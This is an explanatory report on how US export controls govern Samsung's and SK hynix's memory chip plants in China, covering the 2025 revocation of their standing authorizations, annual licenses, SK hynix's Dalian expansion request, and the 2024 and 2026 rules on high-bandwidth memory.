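# South Korea, allied chip export controls, and the Samsung and SK hynix plants in China

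## What do Samsung and SK hynix make in China, and why does it need US permission?

The South Korean companies Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are the two largest makers of memory chips, which store a computer's data. Samsung owns a large memory plant in Xi'an, China, and SK hynix owns two, in Wuxi and Dalian. The plants depend on American chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a license to send such tools to advanced chip plants in China. It first waived the requirement for foreign-owned plants, then moved them to annual licenses with quantity limits, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report.

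The plants make two kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND. DRAM is fast memory that holds the data a computer is currently using and loses it without power. NAND flash keeps data without power and goes into phones, laptops and data center drives. Engineers improve DRAM mainly by shrinking its circuits, and the industry labels recent generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. They improve NAND by stacking more layers of memory cells on the same area of silicon. The two companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors, in Korea.

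### The three plants

Xi'an is the only place outside Korea where Samsung fabricates memory chips. The market researcher TrendForce estimates in *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) that China supplied roughly 30–35% of the company's NAND output in 2025. The Korean reporter 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, cited a higher Reuters figure of about 40%. The TrendForce range is safer to use because it refers to a stated year and agrees with TrendForce's later estimate of capacity in *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026). That article also dates Samsung's switch at Xi'an from 128-layer to 236-layer chips to March 2026. Samsung is now preparing 286-layer production there.

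Wuxi matters more to SK hynix than Dalian does, because DRAM brought in 77% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and NAND 22%, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for a US share listing. TrendForce put China's share of SK hynix's DRAM production at around 35–40% in 2025. In *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that China will have 30–35% of the company's DRAM capacity in 2026. The lower figure need not mean the plant is shrinking, because SK hynix is adding DRAM lines in Korea.

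SK hynix's Wuxi plant processes 180,000 to 190,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month, about 90% of them in the 1a generation. These figures come from a January 2026 article in the Korean trade paper ETNews, which SemiWiki (2026) reposted. The 1a generation needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most precise method of printing circuits, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China. SK hynix therefore does the EUV step in Korea and the rest of the work in Wuxi, which adds shipping costs and makes production more complex.

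Dalian makes NAND for Solidigm, SK hynix's US storage subsidiary, which has no other NAND plant. TrendForce estimated that China supplied 40–45% of SK hynix's NAND in 2025, and its August 2026 estimate was 35–40%. The plant produces 192-layer chips, according to 권, while SK hynix's newest lines in Korea have reached 321 layers. The Seoul Economic Daily has described Dalian's planned output as "around 100-layer", but more sources support the 192-layer figure.

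### How SK hynix bought Dalian from Intel

SK hynix agreed in October 2020 to buy Intel's NAND business, including the Dalian plant, for about $9 billion. It paid $6.6 billion and took over the plant in December 2021, ten months before the US controls of October 2022. It paid the last $2.2 billion in March 2025. Under the terms announced in 2020, Intel kept the Dalian workforce and the designs and manufacturing know-how for NAND wafers, and continued to make the wafers, until that final payment.

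In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, announced that it would revoke the Korean plants' standing approvals, known as Validated End-User authorizations. Its notice still called the Dalian plant "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) Ltd.", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. BIS grants these approvals to a named company at a named site, and the most likely reason for the old name is the staged purchase, which had closed only five months before. The separate listing also mattered in practice, because Dalian's approval covered a narrower range of goods than those for Xi'an and Wuxi.

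China's market regulator approved the purchase on condition that SK hynix maintain production and charge reasonable prices for five years from December 2021. After that, the company can apply for a waiver, which the regulator may refuse. The production commitment covers a business whose only plant in China needs tools that require US approval.

### Maintaining, upgrading and expanding a plant

A memory plant needs continual work after it is built. Parts wear out, and a machine that drifts out of calibration can spoil wafers that have already been through weeks of processing. Making a chip takes several hundred steps, and SK hynix runs its plants around the clock all year, doing maintenance while production continues. The company buys its key tools from a few manufacturers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and delivery can take more than a year in busy periods.

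The Chinese plants rely especially on etching tools from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Its unnamed sources said both companies worried that future rules could restrict the servicing, repair or replacement of tools already installed. Besides spare parts, servicing includes repairs, calibration, and software and firmware updates, according to Nam (2026) in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*. A plant could therefore lose production if its suppliers stopped sending engineers and updates, even if it already owned every machine it needed.

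Whether the US will license a shipment depends on what it is for. When BIS announced the end of the standing approvals, it said it would grant licenses to operate the existing plants but not to "expand capacity or upgrade technology", ArentFox Schiff reported. Maintenance keeps a line making the same chips at the same rate. An upgrade changes enough tools for the same floor to make a newer generation of chips, as when SK hynix moved Wuxi from 1z to 1a. Expansion adds tools so the plant can process more wafers each month. SK hynix's second building at Dalian, for example, would add about 50,000 wafers a month to the existing 100,000.

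Not every project is clearly an upgrade or an expansion, and an official could reasonably call Samsung's work at Xi'an either one or some of each. Samsung has said that the work adds neither capacity nor a new manufacturing facility, which may well be right if capacity is measured in wafers. But the 286-layer design stores 50% more than the 236-layer one, according to 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026), so the same number of wafers yields more storage to sell. The same article, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, says Samsung is converting part of its older lines while installing a new plating line in an empty cleanroom at the second Xi'an plant.

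Maintenance can also upgrade a plant, because if a supplier has stopped making a worn-out model, the replacement will probably be a better machine. SK hynix has also moved tools from its Korean plants to China and brought aging ones back, according to TrendForce's summary of a JoongAng Ilbo article. Its spending in China appears to go more toward maintaining and converting plants than building them. The company invested about 1.02 trillion won in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025, less than 4% of the 27.5 trillion won it spent on plant and equipment worldwide.

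### Whose permission a tool needs

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, often for a stated use. Most US exports don't need one. BIS requires a license depending on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. For memory plants in China, the deciding factor is the use. The US limits apply to tools for making DRAM below 18 nanometers and NAND of 128 layers or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. All three Korean plants make chips in that range, so even ordinary American parts bound for them can need approval.

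US export controls still apply to a machine after it leaves the United States. They cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If SK hynix ships a used American etching tool from Korea to Wuxi, that is a reexport and needs the same US permission as a new tool from California. If the company later sold the tool to a nearby Chinese chipmaker, that would be an in-country transfer. A foreign-made machine can also fall under US rules because of its American parts. For goods going to China, this usually happens when those parts make up more than a quarter of the machine's value, though BIS has set the threshold at zero for some equipment.

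The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering certain goods made abroad even if they contain no American parts. It has several versions, each with two tests. The first is whether the producer used specified US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The second concerns the destination or the customer. An item that meets both tests needs a US license even if it travels from Korea to China without entering the United States. Because nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools, many goods meet the first test, and it is mainly the second that limits which ones need a license.

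SK hynix has already had to comply with one such rule. In August 2020 BIS tightened its restrictions on Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, to cover items that foreign companies produced with certain US technology or software. The rule covered memory chips from SK hynix's Korean plants, and the company stopped selling to Huawei the following month. The US did not need a Korean law to stop the sales, because a company that defied the rule would have risked penalties and the loss of its supply of American tools.

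BIS publishes policies on how it will review license applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application without that presumption. In October 2022, BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced plants under Chinese ownership and case-by-case review for those owned by multinational companies. The Korean plants therefore began in a better legal position than their Chinese competitors, even before any waiver.

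Suppose, then, that SK hynix orders an American etching tool and a Dutch lithography machine, both for Wuxi:

- The etching tool needs permission from BIS, either through the plant's annual license or through a separate one. If it ships directly from the United States, the South Korean government has no decision to make. If it comes from SK hynix's plant in Icheon, it still needs US permission, and the company must also comply with Korea's own export law.
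- The lithography machine needs a Dutch license if it is one of the more advanced models that the Netherlands controls. Washington claims authority over some of these machines too, but generally exempts those shipped from the Netherlands because the Dutch apply comparable controls. For an ordinary purchase of this kind the decision lies in The Hague. American spare parts sent to Wuxi for the same machine would still need BIS approval.

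Neither direct shipment needs Seoul's permission. The Dutch case also shows why Washington wants allied governments to write their own controls. Nam notes that if the Netherlands and Japan aligned more closely with US rules, the restrictions on the Korean plants would extend to tools from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The main forum where these governments coordinate export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). South Korea was a founding member in 1996. Members adopt the lists by consensus, but each state applies them through its own law and decides license applications itself.

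This was a deliberate change from the arrangement's Cold War predecessor, COCOM, in which one Western government could veto another's sale. Wassenaar members tell one another about certain sales they refuse, but the others may still approve sales to the same customer. Additions to the control lists require consensus, so any member can block them. Russia's membership has made new controls hard to agree on since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

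The October 2022 US controls on chipmaking tools went beyond the lists shared by the export control groups South Korea belongs to, so its membership did not require it to copy them. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reached a separate understanding with the United States to restrict exports of their own tools, but South Korea did not take part.

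## How did the plants go from open-ended authorization to annual licenses?

The US controls reached the Korean plants on October 7, 2022, when a license requirement took effect for goods sent to advanced memory plants in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Five days later, BIS also began requiring American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license to support such a plant, even if they worked only on foreign-made machines, so an American engineer servicing a Japanese tool in Xi'an would have needed one.

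Kendler, who ran export licensing at BIS, explained the new rule's purpose to industry that month (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). Kendler said the United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in advanced chips and would now seek "as large of a lead as possible". When a questioner asked whether plants owned by companies from allied countries could get Validated End-User (VEU) status under the rule, Kendler replied that case-by-case review of their applications should be sufficient.

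BIS nevertheless gave the Korean companies a one-year reprieve the same month. SK hynix said in a statement to The Korea Times (2022) that a BIS letter let the company, its suppliers and its partners maintain current production in China for a year without further licenses. Industry sources told the newspaper that Samsung had the same exemption, though Samsung would not comment. SK hynix also said the approval covered equipment for the "development and production" of DRAM. Developing new chips goes beyond maintaining current production, so SK hynix apparently understood the reprieve to allow some upgrading too.

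### What the 2023 authorizations covered

In October 2023 BIS replaced the reprieve with a wider form of VEU authorization, which let suppliers ship to the plants without a license for each shipment. SK hynix had held VEU status at Wuxi since 2010 and Samsung at Xi'an since 2013, but this had not protected them from the 2022 rule, because plants could not use VEU goods for activities described in part 744 of the US export regulations, where BIS had put its new chipmaking controls. The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2023) on October 17 exempted the two plants from the relevant paragraphs, including those on American personnel.

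BIS also widened the list of goods to cover anything under US export regulations that Xi'an needed to develop or produce NAND, and anything that Wuxi needed for DRAM. The main exception was EUV equipment and its specially designed parts, software and technology. The VEU program also excludes items that the United States controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. The approval had no expiry date, and because it covered development as well as production, it left room for upgrades. It applied only at the two addresses in the notice and to one kind of memory at each, so Samsung could not have used it to start making DRAM in Xi'an. Dalian kept its older, narrower entry.

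In return, the companies took on obligations described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). They could use the goods only for civil purposes, and the US government had to approve their customers in advance. The companies also had to meet technology protection requirements, follow agreed roadmaps, keep records, file reports and accept reviews. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decided who stayed on the list.

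The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set a separate limit by barring companies that accept its subsidies from materially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023, an expansion is material if it raises a plant's capacity by more than 5% by adding a clean room (the filtered space where chipmaking tools stand), production line or other physical space. In December 2024, Samsung accepted an award of about $4.7 billion for its plants in Texas, and SK hynix accepted one of up to $458 million for its packaging plant in Indiana. A company that breaks the limit may have to repay its award. Because the limit applies to capacity, it gives companies more freedom to convert old lines to newer chips than the licensing policy BIS announced in 2025.

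### The revocation and the first annual licenses

On August 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would take all three plants off the VEU list. Its *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the program a "Biden-era loophole", although the program dated from 2007 and the Biden administration had only expanded it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, said the administration was closing loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

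The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its policy of refusing expansion and upgrades in a press release but did not write it into law. The legal text, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), deletes the entries for Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and, under its old name, Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). It contains nothing about upgrades, so BIS can make exceptions without amending a regulation, and the companies have no published test to meet.

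The revocation took effect on December 31, 2025. BIS expected it to produce about 1,000 additional license applications a year, which would take a total of 495 hours to fill in, or about half an hour each. The estimate leaves out the wait for an answer, which would be a far greater burden on a plant with a broken machine.

South Korea's industry ministry said it had told the U.S. Commerce Department how important the plants' stable operation was to global chip supply, and that it would keep consulting Washington to limit the harm to its companies. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, responded more harshly. It accused the United States of selfishness, demanded that it reverse the decision and promised unspecified "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. Seoul's milder response is consistent with its need for the U.S. Commerce Department to issue the replacement licenses.

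Those licenses arrived one day before the deadline. On December 30, 2025, two people familiar with the matter said the US government had granted both companies an annual license to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants during 2026, according to The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025), a Reuters report. An annual license probably spares the companies most of the 1,000 separate applications, but it has quantity limits, so they must predict a year's needs. Delivery times in the industry are also long, so a company may have to order a machine before it knows whether it will be allowed to receive it.

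### The Dalian application and the New York project

SK hynix tested the new policy at Dalian. It had finished a second building there, called Mod B, in 2023 but left much of the clean room empty because the memory market had slumped. By 2026 Solidigm could sell every drive it made, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). SK hynix applied for licenses to fill the space with tools from Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, and offered to build a NAND factory in the United States if Washington agreed. It planned two plants in Marcy, New York, at a cost of about $45 billion, possibly rising to $100 billion over time.

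In late August, Solidigm's co-chief executive Richard Chin met Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who appeared eager to make the project work, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters in the report AsiaOne carried. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from then to early November and redrafted the applications during that period. But at a late October meeting, Kessler still did not want to let more American tools into China to upgrade or expand capacity. The department neither approved the application nor formally denied it. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said the White House would ultimately have to approve the deal.

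Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reported that SK hynix said it was asking only to put equipment in an existing empty clean room, not to build a new facility. That is true of the building, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the new tools would raise Dalian's output by about half, and most people would call that an expansion. The company's better argument was that more sales from Dalian would help pay for New York.

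Commerce would have had to grant a license, and the Treasury Department would also have had to waive US restrictions on outbound investment, which limit American funding of sensitive technology in China. Those restrictions probably applied because Solidigm is an American company. Treasury officials told the company they would wait to see what Commerce did. Time was also short, because a federal tax credit for chip investment was due to expire at the end of 2026, according to Anthony Picente, the head of the county where the plants would have stood.

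On December 4, 2026, two people familiar with the matter said Solidigm had dropped the New York project, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The Dalian licenses had still not been granted by then. A spokesperson for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, confirmed the decision and said the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment. Solidigm gave no reason and said it was still considering sites worldwide.

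A weaker NAND market also contributed, one of the sources said. In November prices fell for every type of NAND product, ending a rally that had begun in late 2025, and TrendForce forecast that supply would exceed demand in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. SK hynix had already shelved a stock market listing for Solidigm in October. The licensing delay was probably enough to stop the project, because Solidigm had made the US factory conditional on approval. But by December the bargain was also worth less to the company than in August, because extra Dalian output would have earned less and the New York plants would have opened into a weaker market.

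SK hynix has been negotiating a separate license for 2027, covering the equipment needed to keep its Dalian plant running. TechSpot reported in mid-October that the US had not issued one, and Nam reported in early November that the talks were continuing. No report of a 2027 license for either company had appeared by December 5. The lack of news doesn't yet suggest a refusal, since news of the 2026 licenses emerged only on December 30, 2025.

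### Why the companies are still upgrading

While the Dalian request was stuck, both companies were converting lines at their Chinese NAND plants to newer chips. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that they were raising equipment spending there through 2027. Samsung aims to make 5,000 wafers a month of its 286-layer chips at Xi'an by December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later, according to 권's summary of a Reuters report. SK hynix plans to move Dalian to 240 layers or more.

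Samsung said it was working closely with the US government, and SK hynix said it was installing equipment at Dalian in agreement with US officials, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). 권's sources said SK hynix already had approval to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian and might ask to develop chips with more than 300 layers. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for either upgrade the United States had licensed.

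There are several ways to square this with a policy against upgrades, and more than one may be right:

- BIS may have made exceptions. A ceiling of 240 layers at a plant that makes 192-layer chips looks like permission for one further step. The ceiling could also be older than the current policy, since VEU holders had to agree technology roadmaps with the US government.
- The companies may have imported much of the equipment before the end of 2025. At Xi'an they needed no license for it until then, and Samsung completed its switch to 236 layers there only three months later.
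- Some of the work may need few new American tools. A plant can adapt machines it already has, replace worn-out ones with better models, or buy from suppliers outside US jurisdiction.

In practice, the US government appears to be tolerating conversions on floor space already in use while refusing to let the plants process more wafers. This is consistent with Samsung's public defense that the Xi'an upgrade adds no capacity. But in October Kessler objected to upgrades as well as expansion, so the companies cannot count on this tolerance lasting. Samsung's December 2027 target depends on a license it may not yet have.

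### Should Washington let the plants upgrade?

BIS's main public reason for ending VEU status was that foreign-owned chip plants in China should not have a privilege that no American-owned plant there had. The claim about American plants is accurate, but the comparison is weak because no American company has an advanced memory plant in China that would benefit from equal treatment. Intel sold its memory plant in Dalian to SK hynix, and Micron, the largest American memory maker, makes its wafers outside China. Micron did have a fair complaint that its rivals could equip plants in China without licenses while it could not. Requiring everyone to apply for a license resolves that complaint. Refusing the applications goes further, and it hurts Samsung and SK hynix far more than Micron because they have already built plants in China.

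The security argument is that better plants give China more capability, whoever owns them. The chips themselves are weak support for this argument, because Chinese customers can generally buy ordinary NAND made in Korea. The tools and skills are a more serious concern, because the Chinese government can reach machines in Xi'an or Dalian, and engineers trained there can move to Chinese companies. But Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, already produces mostly 160- and 232-layer chips, along with small volumes of 294-layer ones, according to 권. A freeze at 192 layers would therefore leave Dalian behind a Chinese competitor without keeping the technology out of China. Congress has also shown some willingness to treat these plants differently, since the MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill on allied tool controls, would exempt existing foreign-owned plants.

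The Korean side argues that Chinese rivals take whatever business its plants lose. YMTC's share of China's NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 권 cited. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK hynix's from 20% to 17%. Their combined loss of 5.5 percentage points equals about half of YMTC's 10.5-point gain, and the rest came from other suppliers. These figures make it hard to argue that holding back the Korean plants reduces China's supply of NAND, but they don't show that export controls caused the Korean losses, because YMTC was also expanding and improving its own products.

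The claim that China revenue funds American plants is less convincing. Nam reported that SK hynix would struggle to finance everything it wants to build, despite record earnings, because it must also invest heavily in Korea. But Nam's newspaper, The Korea Times, reported that in late October the company pledged to return $75 billion to its shareholders. A company able to do that could find money for New York if it thought the plants were worth building. Dalian's extra profits would have made the project more attractive, but the link between the two was mainly an argument the company made to win its licenses.

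The NAND evidence supports allowing upgrades more strongly than allowing expansion. An upgrade lets a Korean-owned plant keep pace with technology that YMTC already has. Expansion puts more American tools in China, and the company justified it mainly by citing a factory it has now dropped.

American toolmakers could also lose business because of uncertainty over the licenses. Three people told Reuters in August 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix had been evaluating etching machines from the Chinese company AMEC for possible use at their Chinese plants. Two of the people said the tests began about two years earlier, when the companies were unsure how long Washington would let them import American tools. Both companies denied testing AMEC tools for use in China, and the sources said the evaluations had not led to any decision on wider use.

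## What did the December 2024 memory controls change for Korean firms?

The licenses for Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian cover tools going into China. On December 2, 2024, the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea. Since the end of that month, selling HBM to a Chinese company has generally required a US license, which BIS will normally refuse.

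### Why AI processors need HBM

To make an HBM stack, the manufacturer thins DRAM chips, stacks them and joins them with vertical wires through the silicon. A packaging plant then mounts the stack millimeters from the processor. More than a thousand data wires link the two, far more than an ordinary memory chip has.

AI processors need fast memory because they can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply data. When a language model writes text, the processor has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for each new word or part of a word. Nvidia's H200 processor reads up to 4,800 gigabytes (GB) a second, so one pass through a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, or 70 GB, takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that pass, at two operations per parameter, would take about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's top speed. For a single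 user, doubling the memory's speed would therefore nearly double the output, while doubling the processor's speed would add almost nothing. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users with each pass, but every user's conversation also takes up memory.

Three companies supply nearly all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% (up from 21% a quarter earlier) and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

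Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein inferred these figures from exports by the Korean provinces where each company works, so they are rougher than company accounts. Either way, a Chinese buyer refused by both companies can turn to only one other large supplier, Micron, which is subject to the same US rules.

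### What the rule controls

BIS added a new entry for HBM, 3A090.c, to its list of controlled goods. The entry covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimeter, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The density is the bandwidth of the stack, or of the package if the stack is inside one, divided by its area. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that chip designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The entry also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standard if it exceeds the same density threshold.

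SK hynix's HBM2E, a generation that went on sale in 2020, shows how the test works. Its 1,024 data wires each carry 3.6 gigabits a second, which totals about 461 gigabytes (GB) a second at eight bits to the byte. The area is harder to determine, as The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted when the rule appeared. The calculations below assume 11 by 11 millimeters for HBM2E and HBM3, and about 92 square millimeters for the older HBM2.

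| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, used in graphics cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 |
| HBM2, slower version | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| SK hynix HBM2E | 461 | 121 | 3.8 |
| SK hynix HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |

The result does not depend on the exact area. An HBM2E stack would have to cover more than 230 square millimeters, nearly twice the assumed area, to fall outside the control, and an HBM3 stack more than 410. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. Graphics memory is far below the threshold, so the rule does not cover most of the Korean companies' ordinary DRAM business.

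The entry applies to HBM sold on its own. Once a packaging plant has joined the stacks to a processor, BIS assesses the processor instead, provided that processing is the finished unit's main function. Other entries require a license for powerful AI processors but may not for weaker ones. A stack permanently attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface still counts as HBM, which closes one obvious way around the control.

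### Which sales can still go ahead

BIS applies a presumption of approval to license applications for shipments to China if neither the buyer's headquarters nor its ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Other applications face a presumption of denial. A separate provision requires a license for deliveries to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad, so the company cannot use them to avoid the rule.

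BIS also created a license exception that lets some slower HBM go to China without an application. Exporters based in the United States or in a group of partner countries that includes South Korea can use it, but only for memory with a density below 3.3, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. By the figures above, the slower HBM2 would qualify and HBM2E would not.

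The other conditions are mainly there to stop stacks from going missing:

- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the HBM directly, without a distributor, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant.
- If the packaging plant belongs to an American or partner-country company, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the HBM seller, who counts the stacks inside.
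- A mismatch of more than 1% stops further shipments until the seller resolves it. If Samsung sent out 100,000 stacks and counted 98,900 in the returned chips, it would have to find the missing 1,100 or report the shortfall to BIS within 60 days.
- The finished chip must generally stay below the performance levels at which AI processors need a license.

These conditions do not bar chip designers simply for being Chinese, so Samsung could still supply old HBM for a modest Chinese chip. But companies on the US trade blacklist, such as Huawei, generally cannot use license exceptions. A separate temporary general license lets companies keep sending HBM through Chinese factories if the finished goods meet limits on their final use. BIS set it to expire on December 31, 2026.

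### Why the control binds companies in Korea

Samsung and SK hynix make their memory stacks in Korea, so the US relies on a version of the foreign direct product rule written for advanced computing goods. The rule covers the stacks they sell to Chinese buyers because their plants use American tools.

SK hynix would need a license from BIS to sell HBM3 from Icheon to an AI chip company in Shanghai, even if Korean export law allowed the sale. BIS would probably refuse the license. BIS exempted exporters in some allied countries from a companion measure on foreign-made chipmaking tools, but it gave Korean HBM makers no similar exemption.

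### The effect on Samsung, SK hynix and Huawei

Samsung had more to lose than SK hynix. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM in expectation of new controls. Citing a single unnamed source, it also reported that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which Samsung could still sell to Chinese buyers when Nvidia wanted newer memory. SK hynix had far less direct exposure because it had built its business around supplying Nvidia with HBM3 and HBM3E.

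In January 2025 Samsung told investors that its HBM sales would fall that quarter. It blamed both the US restrictions and customers waiting for an improved version of its HBM3E, so it is unclear from the forecast how much of the drop was due to the controls. The damage did not last. Demand for newer HBM outside China has since grown so much that the lost HBM2E sales in China now look small relative to Samsung's business.

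The earlier sales also weakened the control's effect on China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had built up 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the ban. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million processors. The estimate comes from supply chain research, and neither Huawei nor Samsung has confirmed it. If it is even roughly right, the rule could not have limited Huawei's output much in 2025, when the company also had trouble getting enough processor chips. Any memory shortage would come later, as the stock ran down.

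The US had restricted sales of Korean memory to Huawei since 2020, so Huawei's stockpile of Samsung HBM suggests that much of it came through other buyers. The December 2024 rule covers every Chinese company, so Huawei gains much less by buying through another one. But the rule's exclusion for packaged chips left a different gap. SemiAnalysis also described HBM reaching China in packages with a cheap logic chip, attached loosely so that the buyer could remove and reuse the stacks.

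Over the longer term, the control's value depends on how soon China can make its own HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each, and well below the number the old stockpile could support. Huawei announced the same month that its 2026 processors would use HBM of its own design. The announcement shows that Huawei was planning to do without Samsung's HBM, but not how many stacks it could make or how many of them would work.

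BIS also tried to slow this work. The December 2024 rule tightened controls on the machines that etch the deep, narrow holes for the vertical wires in a stack, and on the machines that later expose the ends of those wires. Restricting both the tools and the finished memory makes sense, because a ban on Korean HBM alone would shield CXMT from Korean competition while leaving it free to buy the equipment to make its own.

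The South Korean government did not protest the rule. Its industry ministry said in December 2024 that the rule might have some effect on Korean HBM makers, but that they could minimize the effect by switching to forms of export that US rules allow. The government thus accepted that Washington would decide where Korean memory could go. That was commercially reasonable, since the companies' largest customers were American.

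### Korean HBM inside Nvidia chips

HBM can legally reach China inside a licensed AI processor. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they meet certain conditions, including a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

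The H200's memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second comes from six HBM3E stacks. If SK hynix wanted to sell those stacks to a Chinese chip designer, BIS would presume that it should deny a license, but SK hynix can sell them to Nvidia, and they can then go to China in an H200 whose sale BIS has licensed. This is consistent with BIS's stated aim in 2024 of slowing China's efforts to make its own AI chips, since a Chinese buyer of an H200 gets the use of Korean memory without Huawei getting stacks for its next Ascend. The Korean companies' sales to China through this route depend on Nvidia's licenses and on a US policy that could change again.

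### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued another rule on November 16, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). It mainly targeted Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centers abroad. The data center control does not cover HBM sold on its own, but the new rule keeps the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced computing goods, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

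The rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The requirement probably doesn't apply to HBM stacks exported separately, because BIS added the five countries to a paragraph of its regulations from which the 2024 rule had explicitly excluded HBM. If it did apply, it could be a serious problem for SK hynix. Malaysia took 22% of Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, and Bernstein believes that much of it was SK hynix's, as 권 reported.

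Korean companies were more worried about a change for foundries, which make chips that other companies design, and for outside packaging firms. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that advanced processors and other advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips. In practice, this covers chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer processes or better. The presumption could be overcome if the designer had approved or authorized status with BIS, if the foundry packaged the chip itself and vouched for it, or if a packaging firm on an approved list packaged and vouched for it.

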